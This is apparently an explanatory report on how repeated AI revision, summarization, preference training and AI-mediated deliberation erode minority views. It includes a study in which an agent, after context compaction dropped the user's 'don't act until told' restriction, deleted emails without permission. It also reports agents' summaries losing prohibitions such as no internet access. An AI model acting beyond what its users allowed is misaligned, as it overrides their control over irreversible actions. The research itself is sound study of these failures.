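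Later studies extended the method to other material. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used repeated translation through several languages and back. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make 300 successive changes to small programs and accepted every valid change. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Conventional software that made random changes served as a control and showed no comparable convergence, so repetition alone doesn't explain the models' convergence. When Geng and colleagues alternated between prompts, the chains produced more distinct sentences, but some sentences still came back.

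### How much depends on the instruction

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models over 12 turns on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. After the first turn, a model saw only its own last answer and an instruction. Some instructions were vague, such as "Improve it", and others named a goal.

When the models revised ideas, the researchers measured how far the meaning had moved from the first answer, on a scale where 0 means no movement. When told to be more novel and surprising, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.73 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.38. Repeated revision can add a lot of text without adding a new perspective. Llama's last answer was more than 16 times as long as its first, but fewer than 9 percent of its phrases were new.

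Code got worse over repeated revisions. Claude's first answers passed the tests on 90 percent of tasks in the condition that asked for speed, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Later turns could help in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy, averaged over all instructions, rose from 6.9 to 40.5 percent. It reached about 82 percent when the instruction was to elaborate on each step, compared with 34 percent for "Improve it" and 44 percent for "Make it better".

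The prompts never repeated the original task, which may partly explain why the code failed. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, repeated in every round the instruction to preserve all claims. If someone told a model only once to represent both sides of the dispute about the house, that request could disappear from the loop before the paragraph on the promise did. A later instruction to make the report "more practical" might then lead the model to favor the sale.

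### Stance and voice

Even one revision can change an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' and language models' revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. Edits by three models were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the essay's conclusion that America wasn't ready for the cars.

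The models also made the essays less personal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. This could matter for the promise, which has force because this particular man made it to his own father.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had a model write much of the text produced 68.9 percent more neutral essays than those without access to one. But participants with access chose how heavily to use the model, so the groups may have differed from the start.

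In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found movement in the opposite direction. In one call, a model wrote an argument for an assigned stance on one of 112 propositions, and in a second call, a model read the argument and named its stance. None of the nine models preserved more than 70 percent of stances under the standard prompts. The table gives the percentage preserved for three of them.

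| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 59.9 | 80.0 | 16.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.7 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 51.5 |

With GPT-5.4, most of the lost moderate stances became strong ones on the same side. If its rates held at every step, a plain "agree" would stay unchanged through two steps about 2 percent of the time, and "agree strongly" through ten steps about 96 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues leave longer chains to future work. The contrast with the neutral essays may come from the task, since arguing for a side calls for firm wording.

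Part of the drift comes from how the model reads the arguments. Nine people read GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon the use of AI and didn't see the shift from "disagree" to "disagree strongly" that the model reported. However, all 20 arguments that were meant to agree mildly with abandoning AI already read as disagreement to most of the nine readers.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) is the closest study to a test of how value-laden text changes over a long chain of revisions. People read either original texts or versions that had passed between AI agents 100 times. The processed versions contained less factual information, a narrower range of perspectives and less emotion, but readers found them more polished and credible, which makes readers unlikely to look for what is missing. The study is direct evidence of homogenization, but it doesn't establish that the rarer perspectives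 were the ones lost.

Research on dialect covers single rewrites rather than repeated ones. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that rewriting varieties of English erased markers of politeness and respect at a rate of 71.5 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for distinctive vocabulary. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the example of a tweet in that dialect for which five of six models preferred a continuation in standard English. None of these experiments measures how much of a minority's moral argument survives each round of repeated rewriting.

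### Summaries of summaries

A summary has to leave something out, so compression can remove a minority value even if the model isn't biased against it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that even a single summary of public opinion represents minority views less well. Summarizing in stages can correct some imbalances. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), models that summarized a whole debate at once neglected people who spoke in the middle, and summarizing parts first and then combining the summaries removed this effect. Both methods still represented speakers of languages with less training data less faithfully.

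The best measurements of repeated summarizing come from AI agents on long tasks. When an agent's prompt becomes too long, a model summarizes the work so far, and the summary replaces the full record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied whether summaries preserve instructions that restrict what an agent does. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. Before the summary, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. In their larger tests, one summary kept 17 percent of such restrictions on average. Repeating a restriction made it more likely to be kept, which suggests that a view few participants voice is more likely to be lost.

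Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked how rules were lost over many summaries in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no design derived from the original. The rules were stated once, in the first prompt. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Nothing in the loop could restore a rule once a summary had dropped it.

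Rules were lost more slowly than they would have been at a constant rate. If every summary had dropped each remaining rule with the same probability as the first summary did, about 2.9 rules would have been missing by the tenth. One likely reason is that the average combines very different models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. The models also summarized at different rates, so part of the later rise in missing rules may reflect which models were still contributing summaries.

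Salle and colleagues then examined 269 instructions from real sessions between programmers and agents. The next summary dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a prohibition. In the dispute about the house, welfare is a goal and the promise is a prohibition. Nobody has tested whether summaries drop moral reasons in the same way as instructions to a coding agent. If they do, repeated summaries would tend to lose the promise before welfare, even if most participants had ranked the promise higher.

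## Training on pooled preferences, round after round

A new prompt can bring back a position lost in an earlier debate or revision chain, because neither process changes the model. Training on pooled preferences does change it, so the training affects every later conversation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely train only once.

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers a response that advises selling the house, and the rest prefer one that advises keeping it. As in the earlier example with 70 of 100 annotators, the reward model gives each response a score, and the gap between the scores that best fits these choices is ln(p/(1 − p)). More pairs of the same kind don't reveal who disagreed with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that no finite set of pairwise choices can identify the different types of annotators, and that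 doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

If training only raised the expected score, the model would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of annotators who split 51 to 49 between two answers. A perfect reward model scores the majority's answer slightly higher, so a model trained this way would never give the other.

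Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before preference training. Training maximizes

expected score − β × KL divergence from the reference.

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for a response to the reference's, averaged over the model's responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and limits how much it can change to raise its score.

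With two options, the best solution takes a few lines to find. Let q be the trained model's probability of advising the sale, q₀ the reference's probability and g the gap in scores. If we set the score of "keep" to zero, training maximizes

qg − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero, which gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + g/β.

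Since g is ln(p/(1 − p)), the odds of advising the sale are

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this result as a power law in which an output's probability is proportional to p^(1/β) times its probability under the reference. Here p is now the share of people who prefer that output. The law also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

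Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to the 10th to 100th power. If the reference model is evenly split between two answers and β is 0.1, an 80–20 preference becomes 99.9999 percent to 0.0001 percent, and a 60–40 preference leaves the minority answer with 1.7 percent. At a β of 0.01, even a 51–49 preference leaves it with only 1.8 percent. These figures describe the optimum, and actual training may stop before reaching it.

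### When each model becomes the next reference

Slocum and colleagues analyze a single round. The following extension is a derivation from their result, not a finding of theirs. It assumes that preferences stay fixed, that each round reaches its optimum and that each round's model becomes the reference for the next. Every round then multiplies the odds by the same factor, so after n rounds

odds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(n/β).

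The table shows how often the model gives the minority's answer if 60 percent of annotators favor selling and the first reference is evenly split.

| Round | β = 1, new reference each round | β = 1, original reference kept | β = 0.1, original reference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 40.0% | 1.7% |

When each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the total effect depends only on n/β, where n is the number of rounds and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. One round at β = 0.1 therefore changes the model as much as ten rounds at β = 1. So at the values of β that developers commonly use, most of the loss of minority values happens in the first round.

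If developers keep the original model as the reference, every round has the same optimum, so repeating the training changes nothing. But a fixed reference also preserves the model prior. Suppose 40 percent of annotators favor keeping the house and β = 1. If the original model advises keeping it 10 percent of the time, the trained model does so 6.9 percent of the time. If the original model advises keeping it 90 percent of the time, the trained model does so 85.7 percent of the time. In the second case, a moving reference would make the majority's answer the more common one in the sixth round.

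Preferences may not stay fixed in practice. Nie and colleagues studied the chat characters on Meta's apps and found that reward models predicted people's choices in later batches of interactive chats with only 50 to 55 percent accuracy, which is close to chance. They attribute this to shifts in the data or to the difficulty of the task. If preferences shift between rounds, a 60–40 split followed by a 40–60 split leaves the model's odds of giving each answer where they started. A small but constant majority can therefore do more to remove a minority answer than a large one that keeps changing sides.

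*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that the current model writes the responses used to train the next reward model. So once the model rarely suggests keeping the house, annotators who favor that answer rarely get the chance to choose it.

In the closest experiment on repeated training, Roe and colleagues gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained them with DPO over several cycles. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, the traits often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. The traits mostly did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the original model.

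This agrees with the derivation, but restarting changes the model's weights as well as the reference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reference's effect. The simulated users always preferred the newest model's output, so the experiment shows that a favored trait can build up over rounds, but it doesn't measure what happens to the values of a minority of annotators.

### Preference collapse

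Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. Raheja and Pochhi connect it with training that has no penalty for departing from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues argue that training with the usual penalty can also cause collapse, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the penalty passes on the reference model's biases. They add that stopping training early can't fully solve the problem, since the training target itself is biased.

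They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the model's responses. In theory, the model then gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In tests, this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

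Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but split the penalty in two. One weight, α, rewards variety, and β now only controls the pull toward the reference. An output's probability becomes proportional to

(reference probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

At α = 1, people's preferences enter in their actual proportions. If β = 0.1, the reference model advises keeping the house 10 percent of the time, and a 40 percent minority favors that advice, the trained model gives it 35 percent of the time.

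If each model becomes the next reference and α is larger than β, the split also keeps the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) from growing without limit. They approach ln(p/(1 − p))/(α − β). With the same weights, the minority's answer settles at 39 percent. This is again a derivation that assumes fixed preferences, and none of these studies tested it over repeated rounds.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a setting between the standard method and full proportionality, because quality falls when answers vary too much. They note that annotators disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. Favoring the majority removes some of that error, but any setting that does this also weakens firmly held minority preferences, because the two look the same in pooled scores.

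Later experiments confirm that preference training narrows what models write. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent random people, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. DPO reduced variety, especially when the training responses came from the current model rather than a fixed set. To counter this, the researchers trained the model to prefer rare, high-quality responses over common, low-quality ones. This produced up to 45.6 percent more variety than ordinary DPO trained on the current model's responses. However, the method protects answers because the model seldom gives them, whether or not they express views that any group of people holds.

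*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) gives more direct evidence about groups. In its experiments with controlled preference data, a single averaged reward systematically served minority preference groups worse. The paper studied only the reward model, not repeated training.

A minority can lose even when no group holds a majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves this for several groups of nearly equal size, each wanting its own option and indifferent among the others. Standard preference learning can select the largest group's option every time. With ten groups, an option that 10.1 percent of people want could exclude the favorites of the other 89.9 percent. The proof applies to a model that gives only one answer, whereas a penalty would leave the other options some probability.

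The penalty need not cause collapse. With an evenly split reference and β = 1, the power law reproduces people's preferences exactly, and at β = 2 it gives a 40 percent minority about 45 percent of the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that whether the optimum is narrower than people's own answers depends on the reward, the reference and the people it is compared with. It also distinguishes between errors that more data could remove and errors built into the training objective, which can remain however much data developers collect.

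### Retraining on the model's own text

Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose 1 percent of a model's texts about the house defend the promise, and developers draw 100 texts at random to train the next model. The chance that none of them defends it is 37 percent. If 10 percent of the texts defended it, the chance would be about 0.003 percent. Rare views therefore tend to vanish first, and if each model learns only from the previous one's output, they don't come back. Researchers call this progressive loss of variety model collapse. It works like random copying among agents, with a sample of texts in place of the group.

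A larger sample makes the loss much less likely, and Roe and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary training on a model's own output. A mystical, effusive tone stayed roughly constant when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 texts and there were enough initial examples. Results were erratic with only 30 or 40 texts. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle in one that began with 26.

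Usually, people or reward models also select which outputs to keep. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that selection by one fixed score eventually leaves only the top-scoring outputs. With many candidates, each round multiplies each text's probability by e^score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the same formula as penalized training at β = 1 with a new reference each round, so a 40 percent minority again falls to about 12 percent after five rounds and 2 percent after ten.

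The outcome changes if different groups take turns. Falahati and colleagues study a setup in which each selection uses one of two groups' scores, chosen at random with fixed weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model keeps producing texts that each group rates highly. If each group's score strongly favors its own texts, the final share of each group's texts approaches that group's weight.

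The guarantee is weaker for small groups that also like the majority's texts. When a group's score boosts the majority's texts a tenth as much as the group's own texts, the proof covers the group only if its weight is above 10 percent.

The proof also relies on a large pool of candidates. Suppose 30 percent of selectors choose a text that defends the promise whenever one is available, and the others do the same for texts that favor the sale. With ten candidates per choice, texts defending the promise settle at about 29 percent, and with four candidates at about 12 percent. With two or three candidates they die out, because their supporters too often have none to choose. In this model, the texts a minority prefers survive only if the minority's share of selectors multiplied by the number of candidates per choice is more than 1. No minority can meet that condition in the usual format, where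 people choose between two candidates.

### Does keeping real data prevent the loss?

Falahati and colleagues present their result as a reply to earlier work suggesting that collapse is unavoidable unless developers add real data. Other proofs support adding real data. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) study a loop that mixes in a fixed reference source, such as human-written text, every round. Without this source, the process still converges, but a small change in the scores can change the end point. They prove that the model reaches a single stable end point if the reference source makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. When people choose between pairs, this share is more than half.

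*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that users' preferences may drift toward what the model already writes. When that happens and developers train only on selected model output, an option with a large enough early advantage becomes locked in. If developers also train on enough reference data, the process again reaches the same end point wherever it started.

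Training can reach a stable end point that still leaves the minority poorly represented. In the 60–40 example with large pools, suppose 40 percent of the real texts defend the promise. The minority's share settles at about 11 percent if real texts make up a tenth of each round's training data, and at about 32 percent if they make up half. Real texts thus keep the view from disappearing, provided that some of them express it, but they don't restore its original share.

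### Putting the worst-off group first

Max-min training is a reply to averaging. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF, with a separate reward model for each group. In the notation of *Projection Optimization* (2025), training maximizes

min_i E[r_i] − β × KL divergence from the reference,

where E[r_i] is the expected reward of group i. Training can then succeed only by improving the result for the group with the lowest reward.

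Suppose 70 percent of people want the model to advise selling the house and 30 percent want it to advise keeping the house. Each group's reward is the share of responses that give its preferred advice, and there is no penalty. Averaging rewards across people leads the model to advise selling every time. Max-min training leads it to give each answer half the time, since any other split would leave one group with a reward below half.

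The same calculation supports the objection that max-min training gives small groups too much weight. If the minority shrank from 30 percent to 1 percent, it would still get half the responses. A small group may have far more at stake, as with the low-income students and the Pell Grant, and that could justify the extra weight. But max-min training compares reward levels rather than stakes, so a group that is hard to satisfy can dominate training even if the question matters little to it. The method also requires developers to decide which groups count.

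*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* takes a middle course by aiming for shares proportional to each group's size, which would be 70 and 30 percent here. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares max-min training with an alternative at several minority sizes. It reports separate scores for the minority and the majority, so a loss for either group is visible even when the average is good. Choosing a voting rule for written statements involves the same choice between the average and the worst-off.

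### Groups that send rewards over many rounds

In federated training, groups keep their data to themselves. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated each country in an international opinion survey as a group. In every round, a central server sent the model's answers to all groups, and each group returned a reward for how well the answers matched its opinions. These rewards came from a small program that predicts each group's survey answers, not from people. The server then combined the rewards and updated the model.

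The server can average the groups' rewards, use only the lowest or adapt each group's weight over time. The adaptive method keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards and gives the group a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If there are two groups with averages of 0.4 and 0.5, the first gets about 73 percent of the weight and the second 27 percent. When rewards are nearly equal across groups, the method switches to plain averaging.

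One task, scored from 0 to 1, was to rank survey answers in the order a group would prefer them. Adaptive weighting had the highest mean score across countries, at 0.61, compared with 0.58 for averaging and 0.53 for the minimum. But averaging was best for the worst-off country, at 0.47, compared with 0.45 for adaptive weighting and 0.44 for the minimum. Srewa and colleagues write that adaptive weighting also did best for the worst-off group on this task, but their table contradicts this.

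The method did better in a later study by the same researchers, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026). *APPA* tested three small models and switched to averaging only when rewards were even closer together. The table gives the mean score on the ranking task, followed by the score of the worst-off country.

| Model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
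| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

For Llama, using the minimum instead of the average raised the worst-off country's score by 0.014 but lowered the mean by 0.075. The mean did not drop for the other two models, so the rule does not always involve this tradeoff. Adaptive weighting improved both scores for all three models. Srewa and colleagues object that training on the minimum discards the information in every other group's rewards, which may explain why even the worst-off country did better under adaptive weighting.

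Results for demographic groups within the United States were less clear. On the ranking task, using the minimum gave Llama's worst-off group a score of 0.294, compared with 0.285 for adaptive weighting and 0.270 for averaging. For Gemma, adaptive weighting raised the worst-off group's score by only 0.006 over averaging and lowered the mean by 0.015. The tables give no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

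These experiments measure fairness between groups and count each group once, whatever its size. "Average" therefore means an average over countries or demographic groups, not people, which gives small groups more weight than pooling everyone's choices would. This weighting doesn't protect minorities within a group. As with the national benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, the model can match a country perfectly on the ranking task while placing a minority's answer last.

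## Studies in which AI combines the views of people

In the federated training experiments, a small program answered on behalf of each country. When people take part themselves, a minority view can disappear from the text the system writes or from the opinions people hold afterwards. Experiments with the Habermas Machine measured both, and the two results differed.

### How the Habermas Machine works

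Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues report the experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
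2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
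6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system writes revised statements from the original opinions, the first statement and the critiques. The participants rank these too.
8. The participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

In the three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether people simply like a text better after working on it for longer, Tessler and colleagues ran a control in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Only some of the revised statements drew on these critiques, and participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

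A minority can already lose influence in steps 2 and 3. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay by members of the same team, notes that the system's only means of ensuring diverse drafts was a check for exact duplicates. It also warns that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words. Their votes would count equally but might go to drafts they don't prefer.

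### The minority's share of the statement

The three main cohorts held 1,047 rounds of discussion, and members disagreed at the start of 803. Tessler and colleagues counted the members on the less common side of an issue as the minority. To measure the minority's influence, they used a text embedding, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a text that rejects the proposal to one that supports it, and located every opinion and group statement along that line.

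A regression then expressed each statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. In simplified form,

statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position,

where w is the minority's weight. If the majority stands at 80 and the minority at 20, a statement at 62.6 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at 58.4 gives it 0.36.

Tessler and colleagues found that minorities, who made up 29 percent of the members on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.42. The revised statements therefore probably gave minorities more weight than their share, but the excess could be very small.

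Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to critique it, and the revision responds to those critiques. This process works only because people in the minority, unlike most minority agents in a debate, still hold their view when they read a statement that neglects it. The system also receives the original opinions again when it revises the statement, which works somewhat like the anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. But the experiments included only one round of critiques, so we can't tell from them whether the minority would keep its weight over ten rounds.

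The weight is also an indirect measure. In the example with positions at 80 and 20, a statement that took no side might land at 50. The regression would then give the minority a weight of 0.5, even if the statement contained nothing the minority had written. The weight may therefore fail to distinguish a bland statement from one that represents both groups fairly. The line also records only support or opposition, so a statement could count as representing the minority even if it left out the minority's reasons.

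The line is a rough measure even of support. Positions along it correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings, explaining 41 percent of the variation. The later essay calls the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue, which a mixture of the original opinions can't capture. In a separate comparison with human mediators, 155 outside raters judged that the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than the mediators' statements did. They saw no clear difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

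### What happened to people's own views

Although the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, the participants moved toward the majority. On average, the gap between the two sides' shares widened by about eight percentage points, enough to turn a 70–30 split into 74–26. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so the mediated process increased agreement more than exposure to other views did.

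The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. These figures probably understate the majority's influence. If people switched sides at random, minorities would tend to grow, because the majority has more people who could switch.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on why people changed their views. Participants wrote in private and never spoke to each other, which removes some of the usual social pressure. According to the later essay, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed their view in 60 percent. This is better evidence of persuasion than any debate between agents, but people don't always notice why they change their minds.

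The model prior could also have shifted people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly. They recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Two of these shifts turned a minority position into a majority one. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 percent.

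Groups whose statements leaned toward supporting a proposal were not clearly more likely to move toward supporting it. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that model bias did not influence the groups. The evidence is fairly weak, because the estimated effect was positive (0.11, p = 0.15) and the test could easily have missed a modest influence. The test also considered only which side a statement favored. A model might still influence people through the arguments it selects, even if the statement is balanced overall.

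### A voting rule that favors majorities

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the minority's weight is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to any one of them. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs and always picks a statement that beats every other one by a majority. If seven of ten people put the same statement first, it wins even if the other three rank it last.

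As a safeguard, Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, a concept that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group a right to block statements in proportion to its size. In their example, a coalition of 30 percent of the participants objects to a statement. If its members can find a set of 70 percent of the alternatives that they all prefer, the statement can't win. The formal definition asks for slightly more. A coalition T among n voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer a set of alternatives whose share of the total is greater than

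1 − |T|/n.

The proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

To block any of the machine's 16 drafts, three people out of ten would need to agree on 12 others that they all prefer to it, since 12 is the smallest whole number above 70 percent of 16. They could therefore block the four drafts they all like least. One person out of ten could block only one draft, and a united group of seven could block all but its five favorites. Together, the three and the seven could block at most 15 drafts, so at least one always remains.

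A simple procedure finds such a statement. Software draws a random sample of statements. It then picks a voter at random and removes that voter's least favorite statement from the sample, repeating this step with new random voters until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population.

The veto protects a minority from the statements it most dislikes, but it doesn't add the minority's value to the text. If all 16 drafts omitted the promise, the three could block the worst four, but the chosen statement would still omit it. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, as one option, drawing a participant at random and having the model write a statement from that person's perspective. About 30 percent of the drafts would then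 be written from the minority's perspective.

The study tested several voting rules on six political topics. Each election had 100 statements and 100 simulated voters, which were personas played by GPT-5 mini. Each rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and had to choose one statement. A statement's score, called its critical epsilon, is the smallest amount by which the blocking threshold would have to rise before no coalition could block the statement, so zero is the best score.

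A rule based on vetoes scored between 0 and 0.0014 on average, depending on the topic. The Schulze method scored between 0.003 and 0.011, which is considerably worse in relative terms, but even at 0.011, raising the threshold by about one percentage point would have been enough. The objection is right that the Schulze method offers no guarantee, but in these tests it rarely chose a statement that a sizable coalition could easily block. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did much worse on abortion, scoring 0.087.

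Letting a model write the common ground directly posed the larger danger. The table gives the average scores on abortion for mixed groups of voters and for groups of only conservatives.

| How the statement was chosen or written | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on vetoes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model saw only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model saw 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
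| Model saw 20 statements and the voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Model saw descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random choice | 0.061 | 0.175 |

For conservative voters, a model that had read 20 of their statements did worse than a random choice among those statements. Chooi and colleagues had predicted that models would do poorly here because developers train them to suit the general population. The model's prior seems to have overridden a view that the group broadly shared. The effect was much smaller on the other five topics. A model also played the voters, so the experiment can't show how real conservatives would have judged the statements.

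### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues, produces a set of statements instead of a single text. A language model generates new statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with them, and an algorithm selects a set that represents the participants proportionally. In a set of ten statements about the house, for instance, the three agents who put the promise first might be entitled to three. Chooi and colleagues point out that this protects minorities without requiring any one statement to express common ground. The set keeps the disagreement visible but does not settle whether to sell the house.

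### Is consensus the right aim?

Some philosophers and political theorists think a better voting rule would not address the main problem. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, argues that an artificial generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and its moral inclusivity. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarizes one part of this argument, which is that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not hold that deliberation should be structured to reach consensus.

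Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine overemphasizes agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions in private. A language model also wrote most of the questions from a small set of examples, and the developers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Removing them is understandable in an experiment, but it may exclude the disputes in which a minority has most at stake.

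Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, so it need not express a single view. In the later essay, common ground means what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

Such a statement would answer much of the objection, because it would keep the minority's position on record. But the machine selects statements by how highly people are predicted to rank them, and a statement does not have to mention disagreement to be selected. The essay also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. The reply therefore shows that the machine could preserve dissent, but not that it reliably does so.

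### Summaries of public opinion

Governments that consult thousands of people often need a summary of their opinions rather than an agreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to score how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

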